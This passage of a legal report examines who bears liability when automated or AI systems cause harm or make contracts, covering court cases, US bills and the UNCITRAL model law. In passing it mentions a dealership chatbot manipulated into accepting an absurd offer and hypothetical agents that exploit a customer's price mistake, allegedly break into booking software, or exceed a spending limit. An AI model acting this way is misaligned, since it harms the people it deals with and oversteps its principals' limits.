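Unlike participants in an experiment, who read a paragraph and can blame everyone heavily, the *Benavides* jury heard weeks of evidence and had to assign percentages of fault that added up to 100. The verdict fits the finding that the human gets more of the blame, but it fits poorly with the prediction that juries will let the manufacturer off.

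### The moral crumple zone

The human in these cases can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused more on those errors than on how cockpit automation had left them little practice for an emergency that demanded skilled manual flying.

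The best objection is that the human often did have control and chose not to use it. McGee could have left his phone on the floor. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She is a poor example of a crumple zone, because watching the road was her whole job and a Level 2 car is only safe if somebody does it. If the law excused people whenever the machine had also failed, they would have even less reason to pay attention.

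This objection is right about some individuals but does not refute Elish's idea. Researchers have known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and a company that relies on a person to do so has made a design choice. The person and the company can both be at fault, as the Florida jury found. Elish's idea is most useful for checking whether the person had the time, information and practical ability to prevent the harm. McGee had all three, while someone who looks up from a film two seconds before a collision has almost none of them.

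The British Act can be read as an attempt to remove the crumple zone, since it makes the company responsible for the driving while the car is in control. The transition demand could bring it back if the period is too short for an ordinary person to understand the situation, because the user would then become responsible when they are least able to do anything useful. The draft UN regulation on automated driving sets no minimum period and leaves each manufacturer to justify its own.

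### What carries over to software agents

The most useful idea to borrow is the British dividing line. A law could classify an agent by whether it is safe to leave unwatched, rather than by how intelligent or independent it is. A vendor would then have to choose which kind of agent it is selling. If it sells an email agent as something the customer can leave running overnight, it should be responsible for what the agent does in that time. If the agent needs constant supervision, the vendor should not advertise it as a replacement for staff. People who oversee AI systems under the EU AI Act have no comparable immunity, though the Act puts no duties on them personally either.

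The conditions for a transition demand would also suit agents. Many agents pause to ask for approval, and a vendor can set a deadline after which silence counts as consent. If the insurance broker's email agent sent a request at 3 a.m. that expired after ten minutes, the decision would pass to someone who was asleep. Under the British standard, such a request should transfer responsibility only if the user could notice it, had enough time to understand it, and could rely on the agent to behave safely in the meantime and if no answer came. An agent can usually allow more time for an answer than a car traveling at 70 mph, because most emails can wait until morning.

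Paying the victim first and arguing about fault later would also help people harmed by AI agents. It works for cars because motor insurance is compulsory and a crash is usually obvious. But nobody has to insure an office agent, and someone whose medical details it sent to a stranger may never find out.

Other parts depend on conditions that hold for driving but not for agents. Everyone on the road follows one set of traffic rules, and examiners have long judged whether people drive carefully. No equivalent test exists for an agent that answers email one day and negotiates a contract the next. A regulator can authorise a car for particular roads and weather, but an agent with a web browser can end up almost anywhere online. In an emergency, braking to a stop is usually safest for a car, but stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself do harm.

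The user-in-charge is also a poor model for most people who use agents, because a user-in-charge has to sit at the controls, sober and licensed, for the whole journey. A business that runs fifty agents is more like the operator of a driverless fleet, because it chose to send them out, can monitor them all and can employ people to deal with problems. The employee who receives an agent's request for help is more like the assistant in the control room, whom the British government does not want to make responsible for the driving.

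## United States: the barred autonomy defence, developers and deployers

The United States has no general federal statute on who pays when an AI system causes harm, so most claims depend on each state's law of negligence and product liability. In *Benavides*, Tesla blamed the driver. A company whose AI agent runs unsupervised has no such person to blame and might blame the agent instead. California has barred that argument since January 2026, but its law doesn't settle which of the people involved with the agent has to pay.

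### A defence that California has barred

Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule applies to everyone from the company that trained the model to the doctor or clerk who used the product.

The law's definition of AI closely follows the OECD's and likewise sets no minimum level of autonomy. A defendant therefore gains nothing by arguing about how autonomous its system was.

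California's legislators acted before any defendant was known to have used the defence successfully, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill. The committee gave the Air Canada case as an example of a failed attempt. The airline had to pay C$812.02 because its chatbot gave wrong advice about a bereavement discount. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want victims to wait decades while technology companies tested new legal theories in court.

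Two industry groups, Technet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted that aim but feared that judges would exclude all evidence about what an AI system had done. They wanted courts to keep admitting evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the point, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, and the final law expressly preserves all three kinds of evidence.

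### What defendants can still argue

Suppose the insurance broker's email agent sends the medical details to a stranger in California, and the customer sues both the broker and the agent's developer. Neither can say that the agent acted alone and so no human is responsible. They can still argue that:

- the disclosure did not cause the customer's loss, perhaps because the details had already leaked elsewhere;
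- a reasonable company could not have foreseen the error;
- the other defendant was at fault, for example because the broker gave the agent files it did not need, or the developer released a faulty update.

Defendants can no longer argue that the agent caused the harm and they did not, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. A good lawyer can use that argument to tell the jury much the same story. The customer still has to prove the whole case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that it did not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. If the error really was unforeseeable, the customer may still lose against everyone.

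AB 316 probably stops a jury from giving the agent a share of the blame, since a defendant may point only to the fault of another "person or entity". But it does not rank the remaining people and companies by responsibility. In a California negligence case over a physical injury, each defendant at fault owes all of the victim's economic losses but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. For example, a jury might award a patient $200,000 for medical bills and $1 million for pain and suffering, and find a software company 70% at fault and a clinic 30%. If the software company is bankrupt, the clinic owes $500,000 and the patient never receives the other $700,000.

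### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A victim has less to prove about the developer's conduct if the software is a product. American courts traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, and developers have argued that a chatbot provides a service or expresses ideas.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

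The decision does not bind other courts, and the judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. It distinguishes an app's design from its content, much as the EU distinguishes software from information. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the developer's design choices shape everything the chatbot writes. It should be easier to apply to agents, because deleting a file or changing a drug dose does not express an idea. An agent's developer would therefore have more trouble presenting a claim over such an action as an attack on speech.

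### The AI LEAD Act: product liability for every AI system

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would classify every AI system as a product. Its definition of an AI system includes "static" computational methods, so it could cover a script that pays invoices by fixed rules, which the EU AI Act excludes. The bill would also treat "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in a product as part of its "design," so a developer could not easily argue that an agent's surprising conduct was unrelated to how the company built it.

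A victim could win against a developer in four ways, by proving:

1. careless design, normally by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the risk;
2. careless instructions or warnings;
3. a broken promise about the product;
4. a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer took all possible care.

The harm could be financial, reputational or emotional as well as physical, so the broker's customer would have a claim that is not available under the EU's product rules.

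A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. If an agent changes through its own learning, the deployer has made no deliberate change, so the original developer remains responsible.

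A deployer that has done neither could ask the court to dismiss it from the case, provided the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay. If the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could be liable in its place and would have to try to recover the money from the developer. This protects victims, but a small business that buys an agent from a start-up would take on the risk that the start-up fails.

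The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which supports the bill, argues that product liability makes companies think about safety during design and not only after something has gone wrong. Developers' main worry may be that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* points to possible fairness and due process problems here, since a company cannot redesign a product it sold two years ago.

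### The RISE Act: immunity in return for disclosure

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client. A learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, holds a licence, owes clients a duty of care and "exercises independent professional judgment when using tools".

To be immune from civil claims over the product's errors, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, test results, intended uses and limits. The model specification includes the hidden instructions the product receives and the guidance given to the people who rated its answers during training. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and would have to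 justify each redaction. It would also have to explain the product's known failures to the professionals who use it.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer would also lose it if it did not update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure, and that omission caused the harm.

In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office stresses that professionals would keep their duty to verify a system's output and stand behind their advice. There is a reasonable case for this, since a doctor knows the patient, has training that the developer's engineers lack, and usually has malpractice insurance. Doctors and any injured patients would also learn far more about a product from the required documents than most companies reveal.

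The definition of an "error" is a problem because it mostly covers output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, and negligence law would normally hold the developer liable for those errors. A developer could know about a dangerous weakness, describe it accurately and leave it unfixed, and a patient would then have to prove recklessness.

### One doctor under both bills

Suppose a hospital doctor uses an AI tool that reads patients' records and recommends doses. The tool overlooks one patient's poor kidney function and recommends too much of a blood thinner. The doctor approves the dose without checking it, and the patient suffers a serious bleed. A simple automatic check for kidney function would have prevented the mistake. The developer has published everything the RISE Act would require, including a warning that the tool sometimes misses kidney disease.

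Under the AI LEAD Act, the patient has a strong claim against the developer, because a safer design was available. The doctor was careless but did not intentionally misuse the tool, so the court would dismiss the doctor and the hospital from the federal claim if they asked. The patient could probably still sue the doctor for malpractice under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict.

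Under the RISE Act, the developer is immune unless it was reckless, so the patient is left with the malpractice claim. That claim should succeed here, because the records showed the kidney problem. But if no careful doctor would have noticed the error, the doctor would not have been negligent, and the patient might recover nothing.

Small changes to the facts would move the responsibility:

| What changes | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act |
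|---|---|---|
| The developer is bankrupt | The hospital or the doctor, as deployer, may be liable in its place | Little changes, because the developer was immune |
| The hospital retrained the tool without permission, and this caused the error | The hospital is liable as a developer | The hospital may also count as a developer, because it modified the product, and could claim immunity if it published the documents |
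| The developer released a new version and left its documents unchanged for two months | The patient may also have a claim for inadequate warnings | The developer loses its immunity if the missing update caused the harm |
| The tool set the dose on a pump without asking anyone | The developer is still the main defendant | The immunity is doubtful, because no professional exercised any judgement |

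The RISE Act's protection depends on a professional supervising the tool, so a developer that sold a fully autonomous system might lose it, as the last row shows. A patient could also argue that a doctor who approves every dose without reading it is not exercising "independent professional judgment". The developer would answer that the phrase describes what the profession requires rather than what a particular doctor did. The bill's text allows either reading.

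Both bills were still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's legislative summaries, *AI LEAD Act* and *RISE Act of 2025*. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

### Colorado gives up its duty of care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Deployers would also have had to assess their systems' impact.

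Colorado's AI Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and xAI then challenged it in federal court. LawFuel reports that a magistrate judge stayed its enforcement at the parties' joint request. Colorado's attorney general had promised not to enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

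Colorado's new law covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. It drops the duty of care for both developers and deployers (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). It also drops the requirement for impact assessments and adds exceptions for research and internal use to the definition of a developer (Byte Back, 2026).

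The remaining duties are mostly to keep records and explain decisions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, a deployer has 30 days after an adverse outcome to describe the decision and the technology's part in it. The deployer must also offer a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and what personal data the system used. Developers and deployers must both keep compliance records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

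Businesses had complained that the old Act was too broad, and many will find the new one much easier to follow. A rejected job applicant is no longer protected by a general duty to prevent discrimination. However, the applicant now learns the name of the company that made the software, which people harmed by AI often don't know. The name is most useful if the applicant can sue that company.

### Mobley v. Workday

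Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

American employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers but also cover their agents. Workday argued that it only supplied tools. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency. She let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional employer's task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an email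 program, which carries out someone else's decision. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

Mobley has not yet had to prove that the software discriminated or that Workday controlled the outcome, and the ruling concerns discrimination statutes, not injury claims in general. Its reasoning still matters for autonomous systems because a vendor looks more like an agent when its software makes more of the decision. AB 316 prevents a company from using its system's autonomy as a defence, while in *Mobley* the software's alleged independence is part of the reason the vendor is a defendant.

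Vendors can fairly object that they do not choose whom their customers hire, and that a customer's own criteria may cause the discrimination. Applicants can reply that if a hundred employers use the same biased tool, a claim against its vendor can deal with the cause, while a hundred separate claims might each look like bad luck. Employers normally remain liable as well, even when they delegate the decision to an agent.

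### What a federal law would do to the state rules

Congress can override state law, a power called pre-emption. Developers generally want one national standard instead of fifty. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress might remove existing protections without replacing them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. President Trump has since issued an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

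Two proposals from 2026 are narrower. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would for three years block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would spare both general laws and rules on how companies offer or use AI. AB 316 would probably survive because it controls what a defendant may argue in court, not how anyone builds a model. Colorado's rules for deployers should survive too, but its rules for developers are less certain to, because many state laws do not separate development from use, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out.

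The same two members, with others, introduced a fuller bill in July. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Trahan's office, would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk obligations on developers in the areas of transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Neither AB 316 nor Colorado's new law appears to fall within those areas. Under the bill, however, if an advanced model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the licensed auditor that had assessed it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill was pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

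Both proposals would exempt developers from some state rules while leaving deployers subject to all of them. A hospital group operating in twenty states would still have to follow twenty sets of rules for using the same tool.

The RISE Act would go further on liability by extending its immunity to state claims. A California patient could not sue a qualifying developer over the dosing tool, and AB 316 would make no difference. The AI LEAD Act would let states keep stronger protections. In a third approach under discussion, Senate negotiators want a duty of care for the most advanced developers and a power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would also override state AI laws. No text was public in September, so it is impossible to tell whether a rule about courtroom defences would count as a state AI law.

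Other members of Congress want more liability. In October, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A few days later, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, are preparing legislation on company liability and other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

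## Electronic agents: who is bound when software makes a contract

Under American law since 1999, a person who uses software to make a contract is bound by that contract. The drafters were thinking of online bookshops and automatic stock orders, but the same rule now covers AI agents that choose what to buy and pay for it. The law is clearer here than on injuries caused by AI agents, where courts and legislatures are still working out who pays.

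### The program as a tool

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or similar automated tool used "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic messages or performances, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". The definition depends on the absence of human review, not on intelligence. A website that takes book orders overnight is an electronic agent, and so is an AI agent that compares hotels and books one.

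Two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent, for example by clicking a button that they know will complete an order. The Massachusetts General Court enacted this rule almost word for word in *Section 14*. Nobody can escape a contract just because no human knew about it. According to the Act's official comments, the intention that contract law requires comes from programming and using the machine.

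In the older legal sense, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, within limits the principal sets. An electronic agent is not an agent in that sense. The comments describe it as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", and the American Law Institute took the same view in its 2006 restatement of agency law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged agent was the company that sold the software, not the software.

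The Act attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", and a person's acts include what their employees and tools do. If a company's computer sends a purchase order when stock runs low, the order is the company's, just as if a clerk had typed it.

The comments refer to the person "operating or programing the machine" without distinguishing between the two roles. With an AI agent, one company trains the model, another builds the agent, and the buyer types a one-sentence instruction. It makes the most sense to hold the buyer to the purchase, because the two companies never wanted the goods. But the buyer has the least influence over how the agent interprets the instruction.

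The drafters assumed that an electronic agent could only follow its preset programming, but they thought that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They left it to the courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

### When a buyer can undo a purchase

Suppose someone orders 1,000 widgets from a website but meant to order 100. Under the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, they can undo the purchase if the website gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. On discovering it, they must also:

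- promptly tell the seller about the error and that they did not intend to be bound;
- take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the seller prefers;
- not have used the goods or benefited from them.

A seller cannot exclude this right in its terms of sale, but it can prevent the right from arising by showing a confirmation screen. The right is of little use to someone who bought information, because access to the information already counts as a benefit.

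The rule only helps an individual who personally makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine. If the buyer's own AI agent orders 1,000 widgets by mistake, this is a system error, according to the comments. The ordinary law of mistake then applies, unless the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error. Someone who shops through an agent therefore loses a protection they would have had if they had placed the order themselves.

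The law of mistake offers less relief. In most American states, a party who alone made a serious mistake can escape the contract only if they did not bear the risk of that mistake. They must also show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A seller who receives an ordinary-looking order for 1,000 widgets has no reason to know that the order was a mistake.

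### The United Nations model law

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, offers a newer template, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. The model law defines an "automated system" as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The system may be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, or non-deterministic, so the model law expressly covers systems such as language models. The American drafters had left such systems to the courts. UNCITRAL avoided calling what automated systems do a "decision" because the word might imply that they have a will.

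The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify that person, the guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. When a shopper asks an agent to buy something, the purchase will usually be attributed to the shopper, even if another company runs the agent on its own servers. The shopper cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected, but may still have a claim against the agent's supplier. Under another article, which resembles California's AB 316, using an automated system does not by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

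Article 8, which is optional, deals with unexpected actions. The other party may not rely on what a system did if two conditions are met:

1. the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action;
2. the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

Article 8 covers strange output from a system working as designed, as well as programming errors and interference by outsiders. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) describes a Chevrolet dealership whose chatbot accepted an obviously absurd offer after a user manipulated it. Under Article 8, the dealership would not have to honour the deal, because the user knew that the dealership had not expected its chatbot to agree. Existing law on mistake would probably lead to the same result, which is partly why UNCITRAL left the article optional.

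The first condition could cause trouble for users of AI agents. Language models are known to make errors, so a seller could argue that a buyer who chose such an agent should have expected an occasional bad purchase. The guide supports the buyer here, because its test is what the user could have expected of the particular action in its circumstances. A buyer can know that an agent sometimes errs without expecting it to order a thousand widgets.

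The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all states in December 2024, but it has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it. Such templates can spread widely, as more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce by the time the new one appeared. The influence of the 2024 text is easiest to see in other templates. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth drew up its own model partly to help member countries adopt the newer UN texts, including the 2024 model law. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting terms for the European Law Institute that also build on the 2024 text. The institute had not approved their May 2026 draft.

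### Quoine: what the programmer knew

Treating software as a tool becomes harder when a legal rule depends on what somebody knew. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used an algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2's program had almost no other orders to base a price on, so it used a fallback price its programmer had set in advance and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

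Quoine argued that the traders on the losing side had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. But no human at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that the program only did what its programmer had told it to do, so they looked at the programmer's knowledge. They asked whether he had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and meaning to take advantage of that. He had set it to protect B2C2 in case market data ran out, so the contracts stood. One of the five judges, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and let Quoine undo them.

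UNCITRAL considered a rule similar to the majority's, under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use could show what a person knew or intended. It eventually left the question to judges.

The majority's approach suits deterministic programs like B2C2's, a feature the judges emphasised, but would be hard to apply to a language model. Suppose a seller's AI agent is negotiating with a customer who has plainly mistaken the price of one bottle for the price of a case. According to its log, the agent detected the misunderstanding and closed the deal quickly. If a human salesperson had done this, the customer could escape the contract. On the majority's reasoning, the seller might still hold the customer to it, because no programmer foresaw the conversation and nobody at the company was watching. Lord Mance's question works better here because a court can ask what a reasonable person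 would have noticed, even if nobody did.

### Moffatt: the chatbot as part of the airline

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian case about a bereavement discount, was much simpler. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said he could not. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website, for which the airline was responsible, and so rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

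As Hacker and Holweg note, Air Canada lost because of negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, not that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare. Another company might win a similar case by proving that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, but not by blaming the chatbot. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its decisions do not bind other courts, but few judges are likely to find Air Canada's argument more persuasive.

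### A €200 limit and a €900 chair

Suppose the insurance broker tells a shopping agent to buy an office chair for up to €200, and the agent orders one for €900 from an online shop. A consumer in the EU could usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but the broker is a business and has no such right. EU law requires member states to allow electronic contracts, but according to Hacker and Holweg, it has no general rule on who is responsible for an autonomous system, so the outcome depends on national law.

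If the agent is a tool, the order counts as the broker's. The €200 limit was a private instruction that the shop never saw. The broker can avoid being bound only through the law of mistake or a rule like Article 8. Both generally depend on what the shop knew or should have known, and €900 is a normal price for a good office chair, so the price gave the shop little reason to suspect a mistake.

If the broker had given the same instruction to a human assistant, the assistant's actual authority (the power the broker really gave) would end at €200. Above that, the broker would be bound only if the assistant had apparent authority. This requires that the broker's own words or conduct lead the seller reasonably to believe that the assistant may make the purchase. The assistant could not create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission.

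| What happened | If the agent is a tool | Under the law of human agents |
|---|---|---|
| The shop knew nothing about the limit and had never dealt with the broker | The broker must pay | The broker need not pay unless something else the broker did suggested authority; the shop can claim against the assistant |
| The broker had paid for several similar orders without complaint | The broker must pay | The broker must probably pay, because of apparent authority |
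| The order included a note that the budget was €200 | The broker can probably escape, because the shop should have noticed | The broker need not pay, because the shop should have known that the assistant lacked authority |
| The broker found out and decided to keep the chair | The broker must pay | The broker must pay, having approved the purchase afterwards |

The two approaches differ most in the first row. There, the law of human agents protects the broker but also gives the shop someone else to sue, because an agent who acts without authority normally has to compensate the seller. A shopping agent has no money, so if courts applied the same law to software, the loss would stay with the shop. The shop did nothing wrong and could not have discovered the limit, but the broker could have given the agent a payment card with a €200 cap.

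The law does not always protect the principal of a human agent either. Hacker and Holweg point out that under German law, a company cannot rely against outsiders on its internal limits on a director's authority. So a director who ignores a spending limit normally binds the company, much as the shopping agent binds the broker. The company can then claim against the director, but the broker would have to claim against the agent's vendor, whose terms may well exclude such a claim.

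### Whether a shopping agent may enter a website

A shopping agent needs access to a retailer's site, which the retailer may not want to give. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar California statute. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the trial court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. The court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

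Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to an article on Mondaq, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. On that reasoning, a customer's permission would not be enough.

On 4 August 2026, the same appeals court lifted the injunction. It held that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court therefore found Amazon's claims under both statutes unlikely to succeed and sent the case back to the trial court (Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the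 assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The court found that only the customer had entered Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool, so it did not have to decide whether Perplexity itself had permission. The ruling therefore does not give customers a general power to let other companies into those computers. It also concerned an injunction under two computer-access statutes. Whether Amazon can forbid shopping agents in its terms of use, and enforce those terms against customers, is a separate question of contract law.

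The court's reasoning may also apply only to assistants that work like Comet's. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the court decided a new question on the facts before it. Comet's assistant takes screenshots in the customer's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. The judges concluded that it "cannot operate wholly independently", as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits. If an agent ran on its vendor's computers and checked prices every night without being asked, its visits would be harder to describe as the customer's own. Even Comet's design partly supports both sides, because the assistant acts in the customer's browser but on instructions from Perplexity.

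Three civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the statutes, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. But if the customer is the one who enters a computer system, the customer may also be responsible when that entry is forbidden. In the Australian case of the fitness class, the user asked for a place and the agent allegedly broke into the booking software to get it. American law punishes only intentional access, so a user who never imagined a break-in would have a good defence. The gym would then have to pursue the agent's developer, who could argue that the user was the one who entered.

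### Whether to replace the tool view

The main argument for replacing the tool view is that it assumes a degree of control that users of AI agents lack. Someone who programs a computer to reorder stock below a certain level has approved every later order in general terms. The broker, by contrast, approved a chair for €200 and explicitly ruled out one for €900. The law of human agents at least has the right concepts for this, because it separates what the principal allowed from what the seller could reasonably believe was allowed. It also has rules about when a principal is taken to know what an agent knows, the issue on which *Quoine* is least convincing for AI.

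One reason to keep the rule that binds users to contracts their software makes is that software cannot agree to act for anyone, owe duties or pay damages. The law of human agents relies on all three, so a legislature that wanted to apply that law in full to software would have to give software agents their own assets or insurance. Sellers also need to know that an order is binding without investigating the instructions behind it. Users can choose a better agent, set a payment limit or ask to approve large purchases. UNCITRAL adds that contracts should follow the same rules whether a human or a machine made them.

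These arguments justify keeping the user bound in ordinary cases, but they do not justify ignoring a limit that the seller could see. Hacker and Holweg propose a compromise along these lines. The user would be bound unless the other side acted in bad faith or the agent had evidently exceeded its authority. The law would also list transactions that no agent may conclude alone or that need extra safeguards, such as selling a company's core assets or making commitments above a set value, perhaps €1 million. For everything else, users would choose a standard grade of authority, which the agent would show to humans as a traffic-light colour and to other machines as a verifiable certificate.

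This would work well for the broker. The shopping agent would present a certificate with a €200 limit, and the shop's system would read it and reject the order for the €900 chair, avoiding a court case. It would also suit agents that deal with other agents, since machines can check certificates easily and a certificate is harder to manipulate than a conversation.

The certificate is less attractive when a business uses it to limit what its chatbot can promise consumers. Hacker and Holweg suggest that Air Canada's chatbot could have signalled that it had no authority to grant discounts, so that anything it said about them would have been void. But Moffatt's complaint was that the airline had given him wrong information about its rules. A coloured label would not have corrected that information, and a grieving customer might not have known what the label meant.

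## Vendor terms: how contracts reassign the risk

A broker who has to pay for a €900 chair that a shopping agent ordered against instructions may want the agent's vendor to cover the loss, but the vendor's terms will usually prevent that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make the customer responsible for what an agent does, and OpenAI and Anthropic cap most of their liability to a business customer at a year's fees. These clauses protect vendors much less against claims from injured strangers or European consumers than against claims from the companies that agreed to them.

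### The terms for businesses

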